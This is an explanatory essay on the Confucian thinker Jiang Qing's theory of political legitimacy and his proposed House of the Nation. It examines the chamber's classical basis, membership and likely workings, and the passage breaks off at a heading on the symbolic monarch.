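# Historical and Cultural Continuity as a Source of Legitimacy: Jiang Qing's House of the Nation

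## Who is Jiang Qing, and what system of government does he propose?

Jiang Qing is a Chinese Confucian thinker who has designed a constitution for China as an alternative to both the present system and the liberal democracy that many of that system's critics would prefer. He is concerned with legitimacy, the right to rule, which a government can lack even when it is in power and popular. Jiang argues that this right comes from heaven, by which he means a sacred moral order, and from the nation's history and culture, as well as from the people, who are its only source in democratic theory. He would give each of the three sources its own chamber in the legislature. The House of the Nation would represent history and culture, and a descendant of Confucius would lead it.

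Jiang is no relation of Mao Zedong's wife, whose name looks the same in the Roman alphabet but has different Chinese characters.

### From Marx to Confucius

Jiang comes from Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province in south-west China. Daniel A. Bell, a political theorist who co-edited Jiang's book *A Confucian Constitutional Order* (2013), gives Jiang's year of birth as 1952 in his *Introduction* to the book. Ying-kit Chan (2025) gives 1953 in *The Responses of Jiang Qing and New Confucians to Same-Sex Marriage*. Bell also recounts Jiang's slow conversion.

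Jiang's father was a high-ranking Communist official, and Jiang himself began as a convinced Marxist who read *Das Kapital* in his spare time while working as an army truck mechanic. In 1978 he won a place at a law school in Chongqing, where he read Locke and Rousseau alongside the young Marx and hoped to combine them in a liberal Marxism. An essay he posted on the campus notice board in 1980 presented Marxism as a humanism compatible with individual rights and democracy. The authorities suppressed it and offered him the chance to confess his mistake in writing. He refused, then made the same case in his thesis, which they failed. To get his degree, he wrote about the humanism of Confucius instead.

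He was not yet a Confucian. During a posting to a remote rural court he spent years studying Buddhist and Daoist works, and he later tried to join a Christian church. He gave up because, he said, "the spirit of Chinese culture drags my legs behind." In 1984 he discovered the books of Tang Junyi, a Confucian philosopher in Hong Kong, and learned that scholars outside the mainland had kept the tradition alive.

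In 1989 the government crushed the student-led protests in Tiananmen Square. Jiang agreed with the protesters' sympathisers that the government had lost much of its legitimacy through the repression, but he disagreed with them about the remedy. He saw 1989 as one of several disasters that began early in the twentieth century, when Chinese intellectuals turned against their own political ideals and imported foreign ones. Minzner (2013), in his *Review of "Confucian Constitutional Order"*, identifies the main target of this complaint as the May Fourth movement, which broke with Chinese tradition in favour of Western ideas. Both Chinese Marxism and Chinese liberalism descend from that movement, so Jiang thought the two sides in 1989 had inherited the same mistake. A few months after the protests, he published an article arguing that Confucianism should replace Marxism, according to *Confucian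 Integralism*, Matthew Schmitz's profile of him in First Things.

Much of Jiang's later theory depends on his reading of 1989 as a symptom of living under borrowed ideologies. If it had been a failed attempt at democracy, elections would be the obvious remedy. On his reading, elections would be another borrowed idea, and the remedy has to come from China's own past.

Jiang eventually left his teaching job in Shenzhen. According to Bell, he set up a privately funded Confucian academy in the mountains of Guizhou in 2001, where he could work with relatively little political interference.

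### Political Confucianism

The New Confucians of Hong Kong and Taiwan, who had converted Jiang, concentrated on the moral cultivation of the individual mind and held that Confucian values could grow into liberal democracy. Jiang called their approach "self-cultivation Confucianism" and contrasted it with "political Confucianism", which concerns what makes a government legitimate and what laws and offices would keep it so. He says that China needs both, but he considers the institutional work more urgent. He also thinks the New Confucians were wrong to expect a traditional culture to survive inside a liberal-democratic framework.

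His main authority is the ancient Gongyang Commentary on the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, a chronicle of the state of Lu from 722 to 481 BCE. Confucius is traditionally said to have compiled the *Annals*. Jiang traces a line of political Confucians from the Gongyang school down to Kang Youwei, the reformer who campaigned a century ago to make Confucianism China's state religion.

Jiang also rejects what he calls "politicized Confucianism", the use of Confucian teaching to prop up whoever is in power. According to Chan, political Confucianism is supposed to criticise state institutions, while the politicized kind serves autocrats. Because the Communist Party uses Confucius for cultural diplomacy, an outsider could easily mistake Jiang for an ally of that effort.

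Li Minghui, a Taiwanese scholar, rejects the turn to politics. He sees no fundamental conflict between Confucianism and liberalism, and First Things quotes his opinion that Jiang's plan, if enacted, could return China to the Middle Ages.

Jiang sets out his case in a small number of texts. *Political Confucianism*, the book that made his name, came out in Taiwan in January 2003 and on the mainland that May (Li, 2003, *The Turn from "Inner Sage" to "Outer King"*). In May 2010, Bell and the philosopher Fan Ruiping held a workshop on Jiang's constitutional proposals at the City University of Hong Kong, because official permission would have been hard to get on the mainland. Four Chinese scholars wrote detailed criticisms, Jiang answered them, and the exchange became *A Confucian Constitutional Order*, which remains the fullest statement of the plan in English. The shortest is *A Confucian Constitution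 for China*, Jiang and Bell's July 2012 article in the New York Times.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

Jiang calls his ideal of government the Way of the Humane Authority (*wangdao*). The word *wang* means "king", and its character consists of three horizontal strokes joined by a vertical one. The Han dynasty scholar Dong Zhongshu took the horizontal strokes to represent heaven, earth and the human, and the king to be whoever joins them. Jiang builds on this reading to argue that a government has the right to rule only if it has three kinds of legitimacy, one each from heaven, earth and the human.

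The legitimacy of heaven depends on whether a government respects a moral order that no ruler or electorate made. A government with a policy of racial persecution lacks this legitimacy, even if a large majority supports the policy.

The legitimacy of earth depends on whether a government continues its nation's history and culture. Bell illustrates the thought by imagining a concerted effort to impose a Saudi-style Islamic regime on a Western country. Even a well-run regime of that sort would be alien to the people living under it, and this is how Jiang sees both Marxism and liberal democracy in China. (Why continuity should confer a right, as opposed to mere comfort, is a harder matter.)

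The legitimacy of the human comes from the will of the people, which determines whether they accept the government's authority. A ruler whom people obey only out of fear lacks this legitimacy.

Jiang objects that democracy recognises only the human kind of legitimacy. He regards the sovereignty of the people as the medieval sovereignty of God with the people in God's place. In practice, he argues, democracy reduces politics to what voters happen to want. Voters may want something immoral, and they tend to put their short-term interests ahead of the interests of foreigners and future generations. His standard example is climate change.

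In *Is "Humane Authority" Politics a Good Thing?*, the political scientist Wang Shaoguang (2010) objects to how Jiang frames the problem. Wang argues that a system faces a crisis of legitimacy only if the people living under it doubt that it is right for their country, and that most Chinese people do not. He cites a ranking of 72 countries from around the turn of the century in which China came second for public attitudes towards the state and thirteenth for behaviour, such as election turnout and the use of violence in protests. He adds that Western democracies often do badly in polls on confidence in government.

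Jiang replies, in Bell's summary, that approval differs from the right to rule. He also disputes that the Chinese public approves of its government. Popular legitimacy in his sense includes freedom of speech, religion and the press, as well as a sense of security and fairness, and he believes the public is plainly discontented with these. He seems right to separate approval from the right to rule, since no survey could measure whether a government keeps faith with heaven or with the past. But he then needs some other way to judge those two questions, which his chambers are meant to provide.

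Jiang has never ranked the three kinds equally, and he has changed their order. Wang points out that in the 2003 book Jiang put the popular will first and called it the primary meaning of the Way of the Humane Authority. In later texts he put heaven first, arguing that it is the master of earth and the human. He also changed his account of heaven. In the 2003 book he distinguished four senses of the word, including a ruling power and the natural sky, while in the later papers he refers more simply to "substantive morality". He did not put the legitimacy of earth first in either version. Jiang therefore does not hold that a long history is enough to justify a government, and an ancient regime that was cruel or hated would fail by his standard.

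### Three chambers

According to Jiang, each sage king of ancient times held all three kinds of legitimacy. No such king exists today, so Jiang proposes dividing the three kinds among institutions.

The House of the People represents the popular will, and its members would win their seats through universal suffrage or as representatives of occupational groups. The House of Ru (Confucian scholars), which the New York Times article calls the House of Exemplary Persons, represents heaven. Its members would be scholars who had passed examinations in the classics and served a trial period in government. The House of the Nation (*Guoti yuan*) represents history and culture, and its members would be descendants of sages and rulers, religious representatives, and other notable people.

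A bill needs the support of two chambers to become law, and the House of Ru has a veto. Jiang and Bell present this as a system of checks and balances. If the scholars proposed to restrict religious freedom, for example, the other two houses could stop them.

The checks are unequal, though. The House of Ru can veto any bill, even one that both other houses support, and it needs only one of them to pass its own. The House of the Nation can neither pass a bill alone nor stop one that the other two support. Its vote decides the outcome when the House of Ru supports a bill and the elected chamber opposes it. But in the version Wang describes, the heads of the executive and the judiciary need the consent of all three houses, so the House of the Nation could block a candidate by itself.

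Jiang also proposes an Academy of Confucian scholars and a symbolic monarch. The Academy would supervise the state, set the examinations for office and recall leaders who neglected their duties. The monarch would head the House of the Nation and represent the continuity of the state, but would not govern.

Jiang concedes that his proposal is a "high-flying political ideal". He names three conditions for it: a revival of Confucianism across Chinese society, a large body of committed Confucian scholars, and a constitutional amendment to give Confucian teaching official standing. He also considers the plan a second-best arrangement until a sage king returns.

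### How much does he matter?

Bell credits Jiang with enriching the debate about China's political future almost single-handedly, and writes that conversations about political change among Chinese intellectuals and reformers almost always turn to Jiang's proposals. Stephen Angle, an American philosopher who studies Confucianism, thinks this is somewhat exaggerated. Chinese political thought is highly varied, and in Angle's experience many people engaged in it regard Jiang as a curiosity, if they have heard of him at all. Minzner likewise places him on the fringes of Chinese academia.

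Both sides are reporting impressions, and Bell is not neutral, since he edited Jiang's book and has written with him. But they disagree less than it seems, because Angle also thinks Jiang deserves attention. According to Chan's summary, Angle's reasons include Jiang's leadership of a growing number of intellectuals who look to Confucianism for meaning and the many revived Confucian practices his writings have inspired. *A Critique of Contemporary Mainland New Confucians* (Xiao Qiang, 2017), a hostile survey, counts Jiang among the leading figures of a fairly close-knit and growing unofficial movement with its own journals. Jiang's importance within Chinese Confucianism is therefore fairly clear, but there is little evidence of his importance outside it. Wang compared search traffic on Baidu, China's main search engine, from 2006 to 2010 and found that Confucian thought drew far more interest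 than liberalism and far less than Mao Zedong Thought. This gives some indication of the audience for Confucianism but does not measure interest in Jiang.

The way Jiang argues has probably limited his reach. Chinese writers regularly call him a fundamentalist. Angle tentatively agreed in a blog post, *Jiang Qing and Fundamentalism*, noting that Jiang's forty-seven-page reply to his critics makes no concessions. Some of Angle's readers objected that Jiang accepts more than one valid way of interpreting the classics, which a fundamentalist would not.

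Jiang is now in his seventies. Schmitz's profile, undated but apparently from the late 2010s or soon after, describes him living quietly at his academy, teaching, receiving guests and publishing less than before. He was then adapting the ancient Confucian rites for modern use. One of his better-known later interventions was a 2015 article against the legalisation of same-sex marriage in the United States, in which he blamed the outcome on democracy. Chan, writing in February 2025, reports that Confucians still argue with that article. Chan also thinks the Chinese government is unlikely ever to endorse political Confucianism, because it does not fit the leadership's ambition to build a capitalist and technological nation.

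## Why should a nation's past give anyone a right to rule?

Foot-binding lasted for centuries, but that did not justify continuing it. So Jiang needs to explain why a government that carries on its nation's history should have a better right to rule than one that breaks with it. He takes part of his answer from the Confucian classics, which will persuade mainly readers who accept their authority. The rest consists of general considerations about identity, obligation, experience and order, which readers with no interest in Confucius can also weigh.

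### The classical doctrine

Jiang took his three kinds of legitimacy from the three horizontal strokes of the character for "king". But Wang points out that Confucian scholars explained the word in two ways. One explanation is based on the character's shape. According to a saying credited to Confucius, whoever joins three with one is a king. This fits Jiang's view, because the vertical stroke has to touch all three horizontal ones. The other explanation is based on sound. The *Baihu tong*, a record of court debates on the classics in 79 CE, connects *wang*, "king", with a similar word meaning "to go towards", so that a king is someone to whom all the world turns. This fits Wang's view that a government is legitimate if people turn to it. Both explanations are probably wrong as etymology, since palaeographers generally think the earliest forms of the character show an axe.

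It is also unclear from the character alone why "earth" should mean history and culture rather than soil or territory. A passage in the *Doctrine of the Mean*, one of the Four Books of the Confucian canon, comes closer to what Jiang wants. It requires a ruler to prove his institutions before the common people, set them up before heaven and earth, and, as a historical test, check them against those of the three kings who founded the ancient dynasties.

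According to Wang, Jiang bases the legitimacy of earth on the Gongyang idea of "great unity" (*da yitong*). The phrase comes from the commentary on the opening entry of the *Annals*, for 722 BCE. The entry records only that it was the first year, spring, the king's first month. The commentators explain that the word "king" stands before the month because the king sets the calendar, and that the entry honours the unity of a realm that shares one calendar.

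Unity of this sort concerns space more than time, since it means that all the states should follow one king. Dong Zhongshu extended the idea to teaching. He told Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty, who reigned from 141 to 87 BCE, that the court could not have unity while every teacher taught a different Way, and that it should stop promoting any teaching except that of Confucius. Jiang widens the idea further. For him, great unity means that each country's political order must follow that country's own culture and its own orthodox line (*daotong*), the succession of sages who handed down the true Way. China's line runs from the legendary kings Yao and Shun, through the founders of the Xia, Shang and Zhou dynasties, to Confucius. A Chinese government therefore has the legitimacy of earth only if it follows Confucian teaching.

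Jiang applies the rule to other countries too. He grants that Confucian values would have no historical or cultural legitimacy in a Western Christian country, just as Christianity has none in China. He says this in a comment he added to an essay by a Christian critic, Lo (2011), in *Jiang Qing's Arguments on the Inevitable and Permanent Conflict*.

A ruler can follow the line and still change some institutions. In Dong's account, a new king had to move the start of the year, change the colours of court dress and eventually compose new rites and music, to show that heaven had appointed him. Family relations, moral principles and customs stayed as they were. Such a king had "the name of changing institutions without the reality of changing the Way". Yet Dong also wrote that a dynasty following a disordered age must change its Way. A Chinese study of his thought, *The Way of Han, the Way of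 the King and the Way of Heaven*, reconciles the two statements by arguing that rule by moral teaching was permanent, but that each dynasty overemphasised one virtue and its successor had to correct this. The Xia had stressed loyalty, the Shang reverence and the Zhou refinement, so Dong advised the Han to cut back on refinement and return to loyalty. On this view, a government could remain faithful to the past while rejecting much of what its predecessors did.

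### The heirs of fallen dynasties

The Gongyang scholars also taught that a new dynasty owed something to the dynasties it replaced, a doctrine they called "connecting the three systems" (*tong san tong*). Each ancient dynasty's system had its own first month and colour: black for the Xia, white for the Shang, red for the Zhou. A new dynasty preserved the previous two systems beside its own by giving titles and land to the heirs of their royal houses. Older houses dropped in standing. According to the study of Dong, under the Han the heirs of the Zhou would become dukes with a large state, on the same footing as the dukes of Song, who were the heirs of the Shang. The heirs of the Xia, by then three dynasties back, would move to a small state.

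These heirs had privileges in their own states. According to the *Luxuriant Dew of the Spring and Autumn Annals*, essays attributed to Dong, they wore their own dynasty's dress, performed its rites and music, and came to court as guests rather than as the king's ministers. According to the *Baihu tong*, they were given a territory a hundred *li* (about forty kilometres) across and could sacrifice to their ancestors forever.

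Neither text gives them any part in governing the realm. They could not vote on its laws or help choose its ruler, and they could not extend their calendar or rites beyond their own borders. They also could not try to win back the throne. According to the traditional histories, the Zhou conquerors first left a Shang prince, Wu Geng, in charge of his family's sacrifices. When he rebelled, they killed him and gave Song to a more cooperative relative.

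The *Baihu tong* also explains that the practice was meant to show that the world does not belong to one family. This makes the practice an awkward precedent for hereditary seats. A Shang heir who appeared at court as a guest reminded the ruling house that heaven had dismissed other dynasties and could dismiss theirs too.

The heirs were not reliable keepers of their culture either. Confucius complains in the *Analects* that he can describe the rites of the Xia and the Shang, but that the states of their heirs have too few records and learned men to confirm what he says. By the end of the first century BCE, the Han court could not establish who the heir of the Shang was. In 8 BCE it gave the title to a descendant of Confucius, whose family traced its ancestry to the dukes of Song. So a member of the Kong family has represented a fallen dynasty before, although the title brought him land and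 sacrifices but no power at court.

Jiang lists "connecting the three systems" among the resources of the Gongyang school in a chapter of *The Renaissance of Confucianism in Contemporary China* (Fan 2011). This idea only partly supports the House of the Nation. It would justify honours for former ruling houses and respect for more than one period of the past, but not a vote on legislation. It also covers only two former dynasties at a time, whereas Jiang would admit the descendants of rulers from any period.

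### Four grounds for continuity

In his general case, Jiang conflates four grounds for giving weight to the past: shared identity, duty to past and future generations, accumulated experience, and stability. These are better considered separately because they do not all support the same conclusion.

The argument from identity starts with how people learn their own culture. A few can do so by studying its philosophy, Jiang writes in the same chapter, but most learn it from the institutions they live under. If a state replaces those institutions with foreign ones, most people lose their sense of who they are. Bell reports Jiang's view that no other civilisation has endured such an attack for nearly a century, and that the Chinese were bound to feel disoriented. No government has the right to do this to its people, so a government must rule through institutions that continue their culture.

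This argument works best against foreign rule. A conquered people has a complaint against an occupier who closes its courts and schools, even if the occupier governs efficiently. But the complaint belongs to the whole people, and it gives no one in particular a right to govern them after the occupier leaves. It is also weaker when members of the nation bring in the foreign ideas themselves, as Chinese Marxists and liberals did. And Jiang does not show that borrowed ideologies caused the disorientation he describes, when China also suffered invasion, civil war and famine in the same century.

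Lo rejects the idea of a fixed identity. He argues that a national spirit is a set of habits that a community happens to have acquired, and that its members may change those habits by free and rational choice, for better or worse, without destroying the nation. Jiang replies that a national spirit has two levels. The everyday habits can change, but the spiritual values above them cannot, "for otherwise it would not be the national spirit." This comes close to making his claim true by definition. If the Chinese gave up Confucian values, they would no longer have a Confucian national spirit, but that would not mean anyone had wronged them.

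Jiang's argument from duty does not depend on how anyone feels. He holds that the state has come down from a distant past and that the living must maintain it and hand it on. They are more like trustees than owners, and a trustee may not dispose of the property at will. An election consults only the living. Their consent is therefore not enough to authorise a break with the past, and an elected president cannot represent everyone to whom the state belongs. Jiang concludes that a hereditary monarch should represent the absent generations, because "inheritance alone bears the hallmarks of status and tradition" that continuity demands. (Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British statesman, also described the state as a partnership between generations.)

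Much of this is persuasive. Most people would agree that one generation has no right to sell off the national archives or leave the rivers poisoned, however large the majority in favour. But a trustee's duty is to the beneficiaries, and fulfilling it sometimes means changing the investment. Future generations may need clean rivers more than they need Confucian institutions. Past generations also disagree with one another. The revolutionaries of 1911 and the students of the May Fourth movement are now ancestors too, and they also left something to their descendants. Even if past and future generations need a representative, it takes a separate argument to show that the representative must be chosen by descent.

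In *The Normativity of Tradition* (2010), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler finds several reasons people can have to follow a tradition, though its defenders often look for only one. A tradition may store more experience than any individual could gather. It also connects its followers to people who came before and will come after them, so they can see themselves as custodians of something that will outlast them. These are good reasons, and Jiang is clearly moved by the second, but they apply to people who already belong to the tradition and value it. A Chinese liberal who has left Confucianism behind does not acquire a custodian's duty just by being born in China. To establish a right to rule such a person, Jiang would also have to argue that a state may compel people on a tradition's behalf.

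The argument from accumulated experience is that institutions that have lasted many generations probably contain solutions no single designer would have thought of. Jiang says less about this than about identity or duty, but his work contains material for the argument. He points out that the *Annals* record the murders of thirty-six rulers and the fall of fifty-two states, and that the Gongyang scholars concluded that virtue needs the support of institutions. The Han dynasty built such institutions, and by his account later dynasties inherited them "more or less". Another Confucian constitutionalist, Yao Zhongqiu (2012), adds in *On the Chineseness of the Constitution* that China's early rulers already had to think about governing a vast realm without clear borders, while many Western models began in small communities. Yao therefore expects Chinese tradition to hold ideas about large-scale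 government that imported constitutions lack.

Experience of this sort is evidence, and better evidence can outweigh it. It gives reformers a reason to be cautious, but it doesn't give anyone authority. Similarly, a doctor's long experience is a reason to take the doctor's advice, but it doesn't entitle the doctor to operate on an unwilling patient. Appealing to experience is also awkward for Jiang, because no country has ever tried his three-chamber legislature. The two thousand years of experience are with imperial government, which he does not want to bring back.

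The argument from stability rests on loyalty, which Jiang thinks is never purely rational and which people give more readily to a state that is old and familiar. A new constitution that draws on existing cultural resources can gain some of this loyalty, while one that ignores them has to depend on force or results. So a political transition in China must draw on Chinese resources if it is to last. Yao Zhongqiu cites the Qin dynasty as an example of the alternative. It unified China in 221 BCE, abandoned the orthodox line, and collapsed within fifteen years.

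The Qin example can be used against this argument, though. Yao also writes that the Qin conquered its rivals by force and imposed a system of centrally governed commanderies and counties, that every later dynasty kept the system, and that it now forms a solid tradition of its own. One of the dynasty's most radical breaks with the past thus outlived it by two thousand years. Whether a new institution will last seems to depend on much besides its pedigree. Where pedigree does help, this is again a matter of prudence, since an unjust order may be very stable.

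None of the four grounds, then, gives anyone a right to rule. Experience and stability are advice to whoever already governs. Identity and duty go further, because they limit what even an effective and popular government may rightfully do. This kind of limit roughly fits Jiang's theory, since he treats the legitimacy of earth as necessary for a government but never sufficient.

### A republic after a century, the Party after seventy-five years

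China became a republic in 1912, and the Communist Party has governed the mainland since 1949. Republican government and Party rule began as breaks with the past but now have histories of their own. If continuity supports a right to rule, it should by now give them some support too.

Modern Chinese government has also gained historical legitimacy on the grounds of experience and stability. A hundred years of republican government and seventy-five of Communist rule have taught officials a great deal, and another revolution would be as disruptive as the earlier ones. Identity may support the same conclusion, since hardly anyone alive in China remembers living under anything else. Jiang can't easily object that republicanism and communism are foreign imports, because Buddhism came from India and he praises its long and constructive relationship with Confucianism as the model for Christianity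 to follow. His example shows that a foreign teaching can become part of Chinese history, although he would not allow it to take the leading place.

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen's case for conserving things favours the present even more clearly. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) he argued that when something has value in itself, we have reason to keep that very thing, even if we could replace it with something rather better. Someone who cares about an old college does not treat it as something to exchange whenever a more valuable one comes along. Cohen did not extend this protection to injustice, which has no such value to conserve. His argument would support keeping the temples, rites and family customs that survive in China today, but not restoring what revolutionaries destroyed before anyone now living was born. It would also protect, just as strongly, any value that has since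 grown up in republican or socialist institutions.

Jiang could answer that the number of years doesn't matter, and the classical sources would support him. Confucius said that even a true king would need a generation to make his people humane, and that good men governing for a century could do away with killing. Early in the Han, two scholars from Lu refused to help the court compose new rites because, they said, a dynasty must first accumulate virtue for a hundred years. Dong changed the test from time to results and set a very high standard, with signs of great order that included empty prisons and the arrival of phoenixes and unicorns. By this standard no regime can qualify simply by waiting, because what matters is whether it follows the orthodox line.

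A republic might well follow a nation's tradition. *Breaking with Qin Rule* (Tang Wenming, 2018) argues that late Qing scholars had reasons within their own tradition to accept one. They had long judged the monarchy founded by the Qin against ideals they found in the classics, and it had fallen short. Sun Yat-sen, the republic's first president, reportedly told a Russian visitor that his revolutionary thought continued the line from Yao and Shun to Confucius. His plan for the constitution gave separate branches of government to examination and supervision, both old imperial functions, and Jiang concedes to Lo that Sun adopted the Confucian tradition in this respect. The republic also observed something like the old courtesy to a fallen dynasty. Its settlement with the Qing promised to maintain the imperial ancestors' sacrifices and let the last emperor keep his title, an arrangement that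 lasted until a warlord expelled him from the Forbidden City in 1924.

The Communist Party makes a similar claim. Yao Zhongqiu quotes a 2011 communiqué in which the Party said it had been a faithful heir of China's fine traditional culture since its founding. This is hard to believe for anyone who remembers the Cultural Revolution, when Red Guards smashed Confucian temples. But the Party can draw on plenty of theory to defend the claim. The philosopher Gan Yang has borrowed the phrase "connecting the three systems" to join the traditions of Confucius, Mao and Deng Xiaoping in a single story. Sang He (2020), in *Statism with Chinese Characteristics*, reports another scholar's view that Gan's version meets the party-state's needs because it defends one-party rule, fits with Marxism and doesn't challenge the market reforms.

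Jiang would call this politicized Confucianism, and the Gongyang tradition offers him a way to exclude it. When Dong worked out which two dynasties the Han should honour, he chose the Zhou and the Shang. He passed over the Qin, which the Han had overthrown, because he thought its rule had been a disaster. A modern follower could pass over the Party in the same way, but only after judging its rule to be bad. That judgement cannot come from continuity. In Jiang's terms, it comes from heaven or from the people.

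The history of the word *wangdao*, the Kingly Way, shows why these other judgements matter. *Wangdao and Badao*, on the website Writing History with China, traces its use by rival regimes. Sun contrasted the Kingly Way of Asia with the West's rule of force. The Japanese army then invaded Manchuria and in 1932 set up a puppet state there, whose prime minister was a Qing loyalist and whose propagandists called it the "paradise of the Kingly Way". Xi Jinping alluded to the same ideal in a speech in Geneva in 2017. If the legitimacy of earth required only the right classical language and the revival of old forms, the puppet state would have had a fair claim to it, even though it could not claim the consent of the people it governed.

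### Acceptance and the right to rule

Wang concludes more simply that consent is what matters. He leaves moral philosophers to ask whether the source of a government's power is rightful, and argues that their negative verdict is of academic interest only unless it changes what the people living under the system think and do. He puts this in Confucian terms by returning to the sound of the word for king and asking whether the world turns to the ruler.

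The 72-country ranking he relies on comes from the political scientist Bruce Gilley. China ranked second for attitudes, which Gilley took from the World Values Survey, with a score of 8.5, against 7.12 for the United States and 5.89 for India. Wang thinks the separate measure of behaviour was unfair to China, because Gilley counted the share of central government revenue from income, capital gains and property taxes. China had no property tax, had introduced income tax only recently, and split the proceeds between central and local governments. Wang also answers the suspicion that people were afraid to criticise the state by pointing to later surveys, in which support remained high even though respondents could say that they did not know or preferred not to answer.

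The figures are more than twenty years old, and letting respondents decline to answer does not correct for the views of people who have heard only one side. Even so, the figures count against part of Jiang's case. If living under a borrowed ideology disorients people, their attitudes to the state should show it. Yet China, under its imported Marxism, scored well above the United States, whose institutions are its own. The figures also count against the argument from stability, because it depends on what people will in fact be loyal to.

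Jiang replies that approval is different from the right to rule. This defends the argument from duty, because if the living are trustees, surveying them cannot show that they have kept the trust. It does not defend the arguments from identity and stability, which are partly claims about what people feel. For those, Jiang can appeal to his belief that the Chinese public is discontented. He and Wang would then be arguing over evidence, which is a more promising dispute than one over definitions.

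Wang also objects to the ideal itself. Confucians modelled the Way of the Humane Authority on the sage kings of the three ancient dynasties, and by Jiang's own account no later government has fully realised it. By that standard, China has lacked legitimacy for at least two thousand years. Later writers may even have invented the golden age, since archaeologists had not proved the existence of the Xia dynasty when Wang wrote in 2010. He adds that if the ideal failed in ancient societies that took hierarchy for granted, it has even less chance in a China that has been through a socialist revolution.

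Confucians have faced this objection before, and they can reply that an ideal may be sound even though everyone has fallen short of it. In the twelfth century the philosopher Zhu Xi wrote to a friend that the Way of the sages had not been put into practice for a single day in fifteen hundred years, yet he went on teaching it. Jiang likewise insists that his plan is achievable with reflection and effort, and he regards the Han system as very advanced for its time. But this reply changes what continuity means. If anything has come down unbroken, it is a line of teaching by which scholars judged governments, usually unfavorably. The heirs of that teaching have a plausible claim to a voice in a Confucian state, but it is harder to see why the descendants of the rulers who fell short of it should have one.

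## Who would sit in the House of the Nation, and what would it do?

The Duke Yansheng would head the House of the Nation and choose its members. Nobody would enter by election or examination. Senior male-line descendants of Confucius held the title from 1055 to 1935, so Jiang would have to revive it. Wang, who worked from Jiang's unpublished manuscript, lists fourteen categories of people whom the Duke could appoint.

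| Basis for a seat | Who qualifies |
|---|---|
| Descent | Descendants of sages; of monarchs; of famous figures in history and culture; of loyal patriots |
| Learning, past office or reputation | University professors of Chinese history; retired senior administrators; retired judges; retired diplomats; "worthies" from society at large |
| Religion | Daoists; Buddhists; Muslims; Tibetan Buddhists; Christians |

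Ten of the fourteen categories in Wang's list have nothing to do with ancestry. Some shorter accounts of the plan give descent more prominence. Eberlein (2010), in *China*, for instance, mentions only royal lineage, sage lineage and appointment.

Jiang puts all Christians in one category and gives Tibetan Buddhists their own, whereas the Chinese government's list of five recognised religions separates Catholics from Protestants and counts Tibetan Buddhists as Buddhists. A separate Tibetan Buddhist category makes some sense in a chamber that represents history, since the Yuan and Qing courts were patrons of Tibetan Buddhism. Confucians have no category, presumably because they already fill the House of Ru and the Academy.

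In the House of the Nation, representatives of religions other than Confucianism, such as a Buddhist abbot, would help make laws for everyone. This fits awkwardly with the distinction that, according to Bell, Jiang draws between "leading" values, which the state teaches, and "nonleading" ones, which belong to private thought. Under that distinction, a state university might put up a statue of Confucius, while Buddhists and Christians would keep their statues in their own temples and churches.

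Some of the categories would also be hard to apply. The Chinese term for the rulers means monarchs, so the grandchildren of presidents and Party chairmen would apparently not qualify. Loyal patriots are harder to identify, because soldiers on both sides of the civil war of the 1940s died for what they took to be their country. The Duke would have to decide whose loyalty counted. The category of "worthies" is so broad that he could choose almost anyone he respected.

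### What the rules leave to the Duke

Neither Wang nor Bell mentions a total number of seats, a quota for any category, a term of office or a way of removing an ordinary member. If Jiang's constitution also lacked these rules, its list of eligible categories would determine who could sit in the chamber but not how the chamber was likely to vote.

Suppose the House has 140 seats. If the Duke gives ten to each category on the list, the religious members hold fifty and need twenty-one allies for a majority. He could also comply with the list by appointing one person from each religion and filling most of the other seats with descendants of sages, which would leave the religious members with five seats.

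The length of members' terms also affects how much control the Duke has over the chamber. If members serve for life, a new Duke inherits his predecessor's appointees and can replace them only as they die. If they serve for as long as the Duke wishes, he can replace anyone who votes against him, so he in effect decides the chamber's votes himself.

Bell says in one place that the Duke selects the members himself, and in another that he approves or rejects people whom others have proposed. In the second version, a Buddhist association could at least decide which names reached him. Bell thinks that even this gives the Duke too much control, and suggests that Buddhist organisations should choose the Buddhist members, Daoist organisations the Daoist ones, and so on, with no veto for the Duke. He thinks Jiang could accept this, because Confucianism can be first among equals without Confucians controlling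 everyone else. The change seems sensible, but it would cover only five of the fourteen categories. History professors could perhaps elect their colleagues as well, but it is less clear who could choose on behalf of the descendants of monarchs.

The main check on the Duke is the Academy's power to recall him. The Academy might remove a Duke who packed his chamber if it regarded packing as neglect of duty. But its Confucian scholars would have little reason to object if he packed the chamber with Confucians.

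The hereditary position would also sometimes pass to a child. Kong Decheng, the last Duke, inherited the title as a baby in 1920 because his father had died before he was born. Under Jiang's plan, someone else would have had to choose the House's members for him for many years, and neither Bell nor Wang describes a regency.

### The chamber at work

The House of the Nation would debate in its own way and run itself without interference from the other houses. It would be strongest in the choice of a chief executive or chief judge, where it could block a candidate whom both the voters and the scholars wanted. The Academy could probably end such a standoff, since Jiang gives it the final verdict in serious conflicts between state bodies.

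The chamber would have less influence over ordinary laws. Suppose China had a public holiday for the Ghost Festival, when families make offerings to the dead in the seventh lunar month. The festival has Buddhist and Daoist roots. Suppose also that a bill would replace this holiday with one on 28 September for Confucius's birthday.

If the House of Ru and the elected House of the People both pass the bill, it becomes law whatever the House of the Nation does. The Buddhist and Daoist members can protest, and the historians can explain how old the festival is, but the chamber that represents inherited culture cannot save the festival. If the House of Ru opposes the bill, its scholars veto it, and the House of the Nation again makes no difference.

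Its vote matters if the scholars want the new holiday and the voters want to keep the old one. The Buddhists and Daoists would presumably vote against the bill. Christians and Muslims might not care about the Ghost Festival, but they could well object to an official day for Confucius. The descendants of sages would probably support the bill, and the historians could vote either way. The result would depend on how many of each the Duke had appointed, and he would have a personal stake in the bill because the new holiday would honour his ancestor.

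The House of the Nation could protect a popular custom from scholars who thought it vulgar, or it could help the scholars override the voters. Jiang plainly hopes for protection. In his example of a bill to restrict religious freedom, the elected house could not stop the scholars without the House of the Nation, whose five religious categories give it some reason to resist. But if the voters shared the scholars' hostility to an unpopular religion, the other two houses could pass the restriction even if every member of the House of the Nation opposed it.

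It may also be unclear whether a bill restricts religion at all. Bell mentions that Jiang signed a petition against a planned church in Qufu, Confucius's home town, that would have towered over the Confucian temple. If a bill proposed to limit the height of churches near Confucian sites, its supporters would say it protected the national heritage, while many Christians would say it attacked their freedom. The Duke, whose ancestors lived beside that temple for centuries, would have chosen every Christian in the chamber.

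### The symbolic monarch

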